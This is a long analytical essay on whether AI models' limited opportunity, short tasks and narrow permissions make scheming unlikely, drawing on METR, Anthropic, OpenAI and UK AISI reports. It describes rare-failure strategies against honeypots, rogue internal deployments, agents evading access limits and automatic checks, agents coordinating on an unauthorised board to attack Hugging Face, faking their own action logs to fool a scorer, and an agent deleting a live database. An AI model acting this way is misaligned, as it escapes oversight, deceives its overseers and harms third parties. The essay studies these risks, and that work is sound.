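Finding the opportunities where sabotage would succeed takes skill, and a model that chooses badly may do less harm than the formula predicts. Anthropic argued that a handful of clearly detected sabotage attempts could lead it to remove the model from important work, modify it heavily or monitor it much more closely. Suppose that in the later year the company notices half of all failed attempts and withdraws the model the first time it notices one. If the attempts are spread at random, the model would achieve only about 0.1 harmful successes on average before being withdrawn, instead of five. Depending on how well the model chooses its opportunities, the same averages are compatible with anything from about 0.1 to 100 harmful successes.

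A schemer might also follow what Balesni and colleagues call a "rare failure" strategy, acting on only one in, say, 10,000 real and promising opportunities. In their hypothetical safety case, the company tests its agent with 1,000 honeypots, artificial situations designed to tempt a misaligned system into revealing itself. A system that acted at random once in 10,000 cases would have about a 90% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, and would then make about 100 attempts in the later year. Anthropic tried to test whether Opus 4.6 could carry out this strategy, but judged that it had not drawn out the model's full ability and put no confidence in the results.

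### What a clean record shows

In September 2025, OpenAI pointed both to models' limited opportunity to do serious harm and to the lack of evidence for harmful scheming. Each point is reasonable by itself, but they weaken each other. If models had few such opportunities, even a scheming model would probably have a clean record. The clean record is strong evidence of good aims only if models had plenty of chances to do harm, in which case their opportunities were less limited than OpenAI implied.

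In the invented example, the model had powerful access in 1,000 tasks in the early year. Suppose it attempted no harm in any of them, and that somebody would have noticed an attempt. By a standard statistical rule, that record is still compatible with an attempt rate of up to about 3 in 1,000, which is 30 times the rate in the table. At that rate, the later year would bring about 3,000 attempts and 150 harmful successes. If the model made no attempts in the later year's million tasks with powerful access, the evidence would be much stronger, because the limit would fall to about 3 in a million.

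In its February 2026 report, under the heading "Experience with prior models", Anthropic cited its experience with earlier Claude models as evidence that its usual training process tends to produce models that don't consistently pursue misaligned goals. Many people had used these models, including Opus 4.5, sometimes in relatively high-stakes settings. Anthropic would have expected warning signs if any of them had consistently pursued such goals, and it had seen none. Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 for this evidence to apply to it too. The company did not extend the argument to all future models, because the argument requires experience with a similar model that is not dramatically less capable.

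Anthropic has a reasonable reply to the objection that limited opportunity makes the record uninformative, which is that some of the opportunities were real. Its staff widely used Opus 4.5 to write code on the company's research infrastructure, and past models' behaviour had not changed in major ways between testing, ordinary use and high-stakes use by customers. A model that had only pretended to be aligned in tests would probably have behaved differently somewhere once it was confident it had a real opportunity. Anthropic also expected customers to report a significant share of highly consequential incidents, even in places it did not monitor.

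Chances to misbehave in small ways are far more common than chances to cause a catastrophe. A model with bad aims and poor judgement would probably take some of the small chances and leave traces. So even if models have had few chances to cause a catastrophe, they may have had enough chances to do lesser harm for their record to be evidence about their aims.

This reply is strongest against a clumsy or impatient schemer. Customers are more likely to notice deleted files or missing money than subtle harm. Anthropic admitted that a patient schemer might do nothing noticeable for many months, but thought this very unlikely, partly because Opus 4.5 had been poor at scheming subtly when testers tried to elicit it. The inference from good behaviour to good aims therefore depends on a claim about capability, and it will weaken as models get better at subtle scheming.

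METR judged that Opus 4.5's behaviour could not give strong assurance about its successor, Opus 4.6, because the changes in scale and training were too large. It based this judgement on information that Anthropic had shared privately about the two models' training and on its own very uncertain measurements.

But METR relied on a clean record too. It agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations". Those weeks are probably better evidence about capability than about motive. Many users push a new model hard and publicise the results, so a startling new skill would probably have become known. This helped METR, which had complained that Anthropic gave very limited evidence for an upper limit on the model's autonomous abilities.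 A few weeks of public use are much weaker evidence about a patient schemer, especially since most of the public cannot give a model the kind of access it has inside an AI company.

By April 2026, Anthropic itself gave less weight to the good conduct of its earlier models. The gap in capability between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was larger than the gap between earlier releases, and the company used Mythos Preview more autonomously than any previous model. The earlier models were weaker and had less independence, so their good conduct was limited evidence of how a stronger, more independent model would behave.

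Real chances to scheme are scarce, but testers can stage as many tempting situations as they like. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in its tests. The institute cautioned that this did not show how the models would behave in real conditions, because every model it tested could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when prompted to.

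A clean record would be much easier to interpret if it came with a count of the real opportunities for sabotage. METR recommended that Anthropic analyse how its staff use AI systems, what opportunities for sabotage this gives the systems, and how the frequency of warning behaviours changes over time.

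## Short tasks

OpenAI's reassurance depends partly on tasks being short. An agent that spends ten minutes fixing one fault in a website has little time for a plan with many stages. It would have to find a way to reach something valuable, act and cover its tracks before the session ended. The next session would normally start with no memory of the last. If every deployment were like that, a scheming model might still do some quick damage, but it could hardly work towards anything larger.

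Short tasks limit a model's opportunity to scheme only when people choose not to leave it running longer. But most published figures about long tasks measure the difficulty of tasks a model could complete, and people often quote them as if they measured how long agents run.

### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizon is the best-known of these figures. METR uses over a hundred tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays skilled people to do the work and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

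METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that the horizon does not show how long an agent can act by itself. The horizon measures how difficult a task is. Agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than a person would, so an agent might take two or three hours to do a job that takes a person twelve. A user can also leave a much weaker agent running all night on a job that it will never finish.

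The 50% figure is also hard to apply to scheming, because a system that wanted to stay hidden would need to succeed more than half the time. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short. But results vary widely between tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model that knew which tasks it could do reliably would have much better odds than its horizon suggests.

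### How the measurements outgrew the tasks

METR first estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 15 minutes, then revised it to 3 hours 34 minutes in January 2026 using a larger set of tasks. It estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it added to its chart in May.

The later estimates are much less certain than the earlier ones. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66. METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to find the upper limit of its ability, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Most of the tasks behind METR's original estimates took people eight hours or less, and METR described even its enlarged set as "nearly saturated". Small choices in the analysis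 also began to matter more. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of older models less. When it added Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November, after METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

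The models did worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scheming also takes judgement, because a system has to decide whether anyone is watching and whether a chance is worth the risk, and it rarely gets clear feedback on those decisions. The result is mildly reassuring about long plans, although METR was testing research skills rather than concealment.

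Models also do worse on AI companies' own research work than on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam used figures published by Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of task that agents could complete 80% of the time inside those companies. He got about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times longer. METR's human testers are new to each task, and a specialist who knows the project might be up to ten times faster, which explains part of the gap. The METR-based estimates are also extrapolated from a different index of model ability.

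If Naam is roughly right, a model attempting a long plan inside a real company would fail much sooner than its time horizon suggests. That would be a claim about capability, and it is weaker than it first appears because an agent's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help.

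### How long people leave agents running

The most direct evidence on running time comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions with its models. For Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the researchers timed each turn from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat as many new users arrived.

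This supports the claim that tasks are short, at least for typical use of one product. But many people use the product, and about a thousand of every million turns would last longer than 45 minutes. A session can also contain many turns, so a plan could extend over several of them. A user who reads only the last message and types "carry on" gives the agent another turn without having checked the previous one. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

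The longest turns grew steadily, without jumping when Anthropic released a new model. The company took this as a sign that existing models could handle more independence than people were giving them, and called the gap a "deployment overhang". It suggested that the growth came from users trusting the tool more, giving it more ambitious work and benefiting from product improvements. The short turns were therefore partly a real limit on opportunity, not just a side effect of weak models. But users could relax that limit without a new model, as they got used to giving the existing ones more independence.

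Anthropic compared its figures with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and warned readers that the two measured different things. Its timings also covered only interactive sessions, where a person is at least nominally present. For customers who connect their own software directly to its models, Anthropic could see individual actions but could not reliably link them into sessions, so it could not tell how long those agents ran. It noted that some systems with several agents already worked autonomously for hours. An AI would have the most opportunity to carry out a long plan in these deployments, which the study did not time.

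OpenAI instead measured its agents' total running time. OpenAI (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, and that before June the agents' total was lower than the humans'. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, the figure adds up the hours of agents working in parallel, including any that other agents started, so it does not mean that one agent worked for three days.

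By October the total had grown again, to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day from 0.5 earlier in the year, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). More than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over 10% were running at least 16. At eight hours to the workday, 5.7 agent-workdays is about 46 hours of running time, or nearly two agents working around the clock for each researcher. That could be many ten-minute runs or a few very long ones, but either way it is far more activity than one person could follow as it happened.

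OpenAI also found that over half of the successful tasks in the previous six months that would have taken a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, according to Irtafax's Ukrainian-language article *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*. An intervention means that somebody paid attention to the run at least once. It may have been an answer to a question or a correction to the instructions, so it doesn't show that anyone read what the agent had done between interventions.

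OpenAI also estimated that agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help in October, up from 13% in March. iXBT notes that some of the increase may come from researchers choosing different tasks for their agents. People still supplied most of the direction, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents rarely did high-level planning. OpenAI's researchers were thus giving agents hours of work at a time even though the agents failed to complete most of the longer tasks on their own.

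### Whether a plan can outlast a session

Anthropic made the argument from short tasks more carefully in its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. The company accepted that a single session might go wrong, for instance because the agent came across text that triggered a harmful aim. Its argument depended on whether that aim could last beyond the session.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that an agent in this situation would already have what it needed to cause a catastrophe within one window. The agent would have to pass its plan to other copies of the model, or to its later self after Claude Code had compressed a long conversation. The channels for doing this, such as shared code, internal messages and requests to users, are plain text that staff or automatic monitors can read. Anthropic also expected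 the model to be poor at hiding messages inside innocent text, though it had no direct evidence of this for ordinary output. It did not think the model could often work out a complex plan from scratch in each session without visibly writing down its reasoning.

Anthropic noted that the first attempt to spread a plan might fail or cause erratic behaviour that would be easy to notice. It also thought that most routes to catastrophe would take at least a few days to become irreversible, which would leave time to stop them.

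The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that a single session is too short for serious harm, because that depends on what the agent can access. Deleting a database, as the Replit agent did, takes one command. An agent might also use a short session to launch a copy of itself that keeps running after the session ends, without the usual safeguards. Anthropic calls this a rogue internal deployment and acknowledged that even one successful launch could have serious consequences. It expected that the hidden copy would eventually run into new safeguards, and that staff might notice it using computer chips in high demand at the company.

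The claim that people would notice a plan spreading between agents is stronger, but a message is easier to notice than to recognise as part of a plan. Agents that work on the same code routinely leave notes for one another. An agent might write in a shared to-do file that the next agent should skip a slow check. That could be sabotage or housekeeping, and a person who read it would probably assume it was housekeeping.

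A harmless case from OpenAI shows how quickly information can travel between agents. One of its models, designed to run for long periods, was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to report its results only on an internal channel, but the model got around its restrictions and posted them on the contest's public page. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Several later record entries built on the method, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing. People did notice the model's behavior, as Anthropic's argument predicts, but by then the information had reached a competitor's model and could not be withdrawn.

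Running many agents at once helps with some plans more than others. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. Some harm can be divided in the same way. Agents that each slant one research summary do not need to know about one another, and Anthropic said that this part of its argument did not directly address such simple, scattered acts. Breaking into a protected system is more like METR's long tasks, since each step reveals the next obstacle. It requires either one long run or a series of agents that pass on what they have learned. Agents can organise such handovers themselves. METR found that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 had coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

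Copies of a model could also share a plan without communicating, if they had learned it in training. Anthropic conceded that its safeguards might work less well if a skilled person had tampered with the training data, because the data could then include instructions for what to do and how to coordinate. It doubted that such instructions would help much, since the model would still have to adapt them to circumstances the attacker had not foreseen.

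Anthropic's argument concerned Opus 4.6 and relied partly on that model's limits. In an internal survey, none of 16 staff thought better tools could enable it to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. They singled out its difficulty managing week-long tasks with the usual ambiguity. If GPT-6 Astra can complete week-long tasks in METR's tests, that part of the argument needs new evidence for newer models, though METR's tasks are less ambiguous than the work Anthropic's staff had in mind.

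### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that deployed models had little opportunity to scheme harmfully. Ten months later, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), it wrote that the persistence of long-running models "gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions". OpenAI was describing a model that had posted its contest results in public.

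OpenAI had given a limited group of its own staff access to the model and monitored its use. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction. This one often kept trying, and in the contest it found a way around the limits on outside access in about an hour. In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been asked to solve, and evaded an automatic check that had blocked its first attempt. It openly said that it was doing this.

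OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed these behaviours. The company said this was partly because evaluations built for shorter tasks may not reveal what a model does after hours of failed attempts. Its controls also judged one action at a time, and a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result that nobody would have approved. OpenAI expected that long runs could last "hours, days, or even weeks".

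Neither case is clear evidence of scheming. In both, the model was pursuing the task it had been given, and in the second it did not hide its intentions from the user. But a schemer would benefit from the same persistence. A barrier that fails one time in a hundred will usually stop a model that tries it once, but a model that makes a hundred independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99^100).

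OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions better, because it had found that its models got worse at this during long runs. It also added a monitor that reviews each run as a whole and can pause it until the user has looked at it. OpenAI then restored limited access.

The episode gives some support to restricting access as a safeguard, because OpenAI was able to find the problems and withdraw the model while it was monitoring a small number of users. The evidence for the repaired version is weaker. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. It judged everything they missed to be of low severity, including an unsuccessful and unjustified attempt to access other employees' machines. OpenAI acknowledged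 that a replay may not reproduce the original behaviour, and safeguards designed around known failures should do well on those failures. OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since access resumed, but that is a short record for a kind of model that may run for weeks at a time.

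## Limited permissions

Even an agent that runs for a week may do little harm if its permissions are narrow, because it cannot misuse a system it has no permission to access. An agent that can open only a folder of holiday photographs might delete them all, but it cannot empty a bank account, whatever its skill or aims.

Security engineers applied this idea to people and ordinary software long before AI agents existed. They call it least privilege, which means giving each user or program only the access its job requires.

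Least privilege works only if the barriers hold, and some agents broke out of test environments in 2026. Even perfect barriers do not protect what is inside them, so much depends on granted access, meaning what a model's deployers intended it to reach. Models used inside AI companies are granted a great deal of access.

### What permissions cover

An AI agent acts through an account, as an employee does. When the agent tries to open a file, the computer checks whether the account has permission, but usually not whether a person or an AI model is making the request. An agent running in an employee's session therefore has the employee's access, unless someone has set a separate limit for the agent.

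| Permission | Narrow version | Wide version | What a scheming model could do with the wide version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Read one project folder | Read and change most of the company's documents | Alter records or learn the company's plans |
| Credentials | A temporary key to one service | An employee's own logins | Act in the employee's name |
| Code changes | Suggest a change that a person must accept | Change working software directly | Put a fault into a program that others rely on |
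| Network | No connection to the internet | Free use of the internet | Send confidential data out of the company |
| Computing power | A small fixed allowance | Freedom to start new jobs on the company's machines | Run more agents that nobody asked for |

Permissions also combine, so an agent may have more access than its own permissions suggest. If an agent is allowed to edit only one small program, but a server runs that program every night with an administrator's rights, the agent can do whatever the administrator can by editing the program and waiting for the next run. Credentials have a similar effect, because one login often gives access to a place where the company stores others.

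AI models need powerful chips to run, so an agent that can start new jobs on a company's machines may also be able to start more agents. This is a reason for concern about access to computing power, even though it looks like the least alarming row of the table.

### Why AI companies give their own models the widest access

Developers use their models to build the next generation, and agents need access to the company's code, experiments and chips to do that work. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's internal code by June 2026, and that the share of OpenAI's computing power devoted to writing internal AI code grew a hundredfold in six months. Neither figure measures permissions, but an agent that writes most of the code a company runs has some influence over most of what the company's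 computers do.

Convenience also leads people to give agents broad permissions. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), an episode of the careers charity's podcast presented by Rob Wiblin, describes how agents at AI companies usually work with an employee's normal tools. Many users also switch off the agent's requests for approval before each action, a setting known informally as "YOLO mode". The agent can then use all of the user's permissions without asking.

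If an agent took 300 actions in an hour, for example, and each approval took ten seconds, the user would spend 50 minutes of that hour approving actions. Many of OpenAI's researchers run at least four agents at once, and at that rate four agents would require three hours and twenty minutes of approvals for every hour of work. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, told a Senate subcommittee that agents often do too much, too fast, for people to supervise them in detail.

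AI companies also use their strongest models internally first. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that much of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research came from staff using unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. Transformer adds that researchers sometimes work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the guardrails of the public product. These newer and sometimes less restrained models start out among the company's most important systems, whereas an outside customer has to decide to connect an agent to its systems.

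Harm that starts in a restricted setting can spread beyond it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that the danger was like a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were not passengers.

### METR's study of four AI companies

The best public evidence on access inside AI companies comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published on 19 May 2026. It covers 16 February to 16 March, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

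Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought, the unedited text in which a model works through a problem. The companies also shared unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on what unpublished information could be made public, and then wrote the public report.

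METR assessed whole companies and designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, regardless of model releases. Most earlier assessments had looked at a single model around its release.

METR grouped its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. To assess means, it used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. The agents were strongest where they could easily check their progress. On MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents must reproduce a complex program without seeing its original code, they completed tasks that would take a person weeks. They did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

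To assess motive, METR relied mostly on real misbehaviour and gave little weight to artificial demonstrations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* counts 44 incidents in the report in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The incidents came from system cards, private reports by the companies and METR's own tests. METR rated each one on how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond what the user wanted and how much it had done to avoid detection. The count shows that such behaviour happens but not how often, because nobody knows how many similar incidents went unreported or how many ordinary tasks agents carried out without incident.

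Permissions and motive are hard to separate, because narrow permissions may give an agent that badly needs to finish its task a reason to look elsewhere. An evaluation told Claude Opus 4.6 to use a particular account to reach GPT-3.5, but the account had run out of credit. The model reasoned that only the final output was scored, so it searched the internet for someone offering a free AI model and used that. 80,000 Hours argues that limits on computing power were the main reason a model in mid-2026 might start a rogue deployment, because extra computing power would help it finish the task. So the motive METR found does not require a long-term hidden aim.

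METR assessed opportunity by looking at agents' permissions and the companies' monitoring. Akerman, a law firm that summarised the report for chief executives, writes that the strongest agents worked with permissions and oversight comparable to a human employee's. METR did not see any of the four companies impose strict, universal limits on what agents could access or require human review of all their actions. A METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing how well the company monitored its agents.

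Some limits did exist, though they were not universal. An AI company's most valuable files are its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. According to 80,000 Hours, two people had to approve access to the weights at Anthropic and OpenAI, so an agent with one employee's permissions would still have needed another person's approval. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule but may not have introduced it by May 2026, and Meta was not known to have one.

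An agent also has more opportunity to cause harm than an employee with the same permissions. Companies set staff permissions for people who work at human speed, sleep at night and can lose their jobs. A researcher with access to 100,000 documents will open a few dozen of them in a week, whereas an agent could search them all. A company that only compares access lists will miss this difference.

### What METR concluded

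METR defined a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that internal agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments" but lacked the means to make them highly robust, meaning able to survive security and monitoring measures.

The word "plausibly" is important, but summaries tend to omit it. The 80,000 Hours introduction, for instance, states without qualification that models now have all three. METR judged that an agent could have started a rogue deployment of this kind, but did not report that any had.

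The word "small" also matters. 80,000 Hours estimates that the likely scale is enough computing power to run about one copy of a leading model. A single unauthorised agent could do some damage, but far less than the catastrophes that worry researchers most. The finding therefore does not contradict OpenAI's September 2025 reassurance about significant harm, which may not have covered internal use anyway.

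Still, METR's finding changes the reason for reassurance. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* quotes the full report as saying that agents lacked "sufficient capability to hide a rogue deployment of significant scale" from an active investigation, or to keep one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. The companies' permissions had already given agents enough room to start a rogue deployment, so the barrier to a larger one was mainly capability.

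Limited capability was a real barrier to sustained rogue deployments in early 2026. To keep one going for weeks, an agent would have to renew its access, start backup copies and keep its records consistent in case anyone checked them. One bad mistake could end it. 80,000 Hours gives two examples of how poorly models handled long, messy projects. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as it could, and in four attempts it made nothing. In the other, Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a shop in San Francisco. The AI ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale, and its scheduling mistakes closed the shop for three days. Neither project tested concealment, but both required the same kind of open-ended planning with little feedback that a rogue deployment would.

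Models' judgement may improve more slowly than their coding. Developers have made much of their recent progress through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Newsroom America explains that this works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. METR's results in November 2026 still showed models falling short on tasks that needed judgement. But METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to "increase substantially in the coming months", and developers are working hard on the planning skills that the agents lacked.

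If one of the four companies had kept its March permissions but switched to a model that was good at long-term planning, it would have lost the main barrier to a small rogue deployment becoming robust. In April, Anthropic had reached a similar view of its own position and declined to rely on limited affordances alone for Mythos Preview.

### How much weight the study can bear

METR had more freedom than in most earlier work of this kind, because the four companies had no right to approve the industry-wide report. But METR openly acknowledged making compromises to get them to take part.

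Any company could leave silently at any point before approving the use of its unpublished information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company began the exercise and dropped out. The companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR said that some interesting supporting details were removed in this way. It also depends on good relations with the companies. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

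These pressures all push towards a gentler report, so they give no reason to think that METR exaggerated how much access agents had. However, readers cannot tell from the report whether agents had much wider permissions at one company than at another, which is what a regulator or customer would most like to know. The redactions affect the reassuring half of the verdict less, because METR could test the models' abilities itself, but that half depends on each company having shared its strongest model.

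METR's later work shows that better access does not guarantee fuller publication. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR researchers company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk staff. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic gave up any veto over what METR publishes, but it could still require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR could say publicly whether it thought the redactions were justified.

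The following month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other AI developers. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but outsiders could check only part of the basis for them. METR told readers more about what was missing than it had in the pilot.

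METR tentatively planned a second round of the four-company study for late 2026, but it does not seem to have appeared by late November. In late October, METR still listed only the February–March report. The November assessment was a separate project on how much AI was speeding up research at one company, Anthropic. The most recent cross-company evidence on permissions therefore dates from March 2026, before training finished on the unreleased models that Anthropic's staff were using by the autumn.

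### Permissions at other companies

Far less is known about what agents outside the AI companies can access. A survey can count the firms that use agents, but adoption is a poor measure of access. A retailer may use hundreds of agents to answer questions about deliveries, all reading from an order list they cannot change. An insurer may use a handful that approve and pay claims. The survey would count each firm once, though an agent at the insurer has far more opportunity to do harm.

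The managers who answer surveys may not know what their firms' agents can access. An agent often gets its access from whichever employee starts it. If an accountant runs an agent in her own session and turns off approval requests, it can do whatever she can do in the accounts system, even if her company's policy describes its use of agents as cautious and limited.

80,000 Hours says, without giving data, that most people using agents in tech companies switch off those requests and that AI companies may be more careful than others. Akerman warns that the risks METR found extend to a growing share of businesses. That is reasonable for the misbehaviour, since customers use many of the same models, but METR's findings about permissions cover only the four companies it studied. For other companies, somebody would have to find out whose credentials the agents use, what systems the agents can change,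 and how many of their actions go ahead without approval.

Without those figures, neither side can support a strong claim. Agents at most firms may well have narrow permissions, as the argument from limited opportunity assumes. But the argument fails if a few firms have given an agent wide access to something important, and growing adoption makes it more likely that some have. The Replit agent that deleted a live database in 2025 was working for an ordinary customer. In a survey of adoption, that customer would have looked the same as one whose agent was working on a copy of the database.

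## Access that agents gained without permission

A list of permissions covers only an agent's granted access, but the harm the agent can do also depends on its gained access, meaning anything it reaches beyond that list. For example, a company might say that a test machine has no internet connection when a technician has left the connection on. An agent on that machine could contact almost anyone online without having permission to use the internet.

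Claims that an AI has little opportunity to cause harm usually describe the access it was granted, because a company can look that up. A deployer's mistake, like the technician's, can let out even a weak model. Getting past a barrier that nobody has left open takes skill and persistence, so it becomes more likely as models improve. More capable agents are also better at finding deployers' mistakes.

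In 2026, agents gained access in both ways, at organisations that knew the risks better than almost anyone.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. In the benchmark it used, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without the internet, and it left out some of the safeguards of its public products. But the agents could install software through a shared internal service, and they found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another through it.

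OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

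OpenAI described the damage in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform, and some copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Agents also attacked OpenAI's network, and by 19 July they had administrator access to a cluster of its research computers. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

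In May, agents in training runs for new research models had begun leaving one another messages and reaching the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this late that month. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out the shared service. Security staff rebuilt it, incidentally erasing the message board, and testing resumed. The leaders of that response did not know how significant the board was, and by 8 July agents had set up another. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

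Anthropic had argued that a plan spreading between agents would probably be noticed, because agents pass messages in readable text. Someone at OpenAI did notice the messages, but the warning did not reach the people who could have acted on it.

The message board also let the other agents use what one agent discovered. Suppose that 20,000 agents each have a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding a way out of their test environment. On average four will find one, and the chance that at least one does is about 98% (1 − 0.9998^20,000). Only those few get out if the agents are isolated, but all 20,000 may if one of them can post its method where the rest will see it. In July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. The next day, after the same agent had found a way into Hugging Face's servers, over 90% of the agents then established on the board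 joined the attack.

### Why the agents attacked

The agents were trying to pass their test. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible by the required route. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data without using the required flaw. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded that an automated scorer would check their method and fail them, so they spent days trying to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. Wijk and colleagues judged that the attack on Hugging Face "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the data they already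 had.

Some agents concealed what they were doing. At least 20% of those studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained faked entries. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of this technique, although they could have missed subtler ones. The agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks at both companies, but seldom about deceiving people. In one of the clearest cases, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description.

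This looks more like cheating on a test than scheming. Agents described their plans openly in written reasoning that OpenAI could read, whereas a competent schemer would have tried to hide them. Their aim was also ordinary for a trained model, since training rewards high scores.

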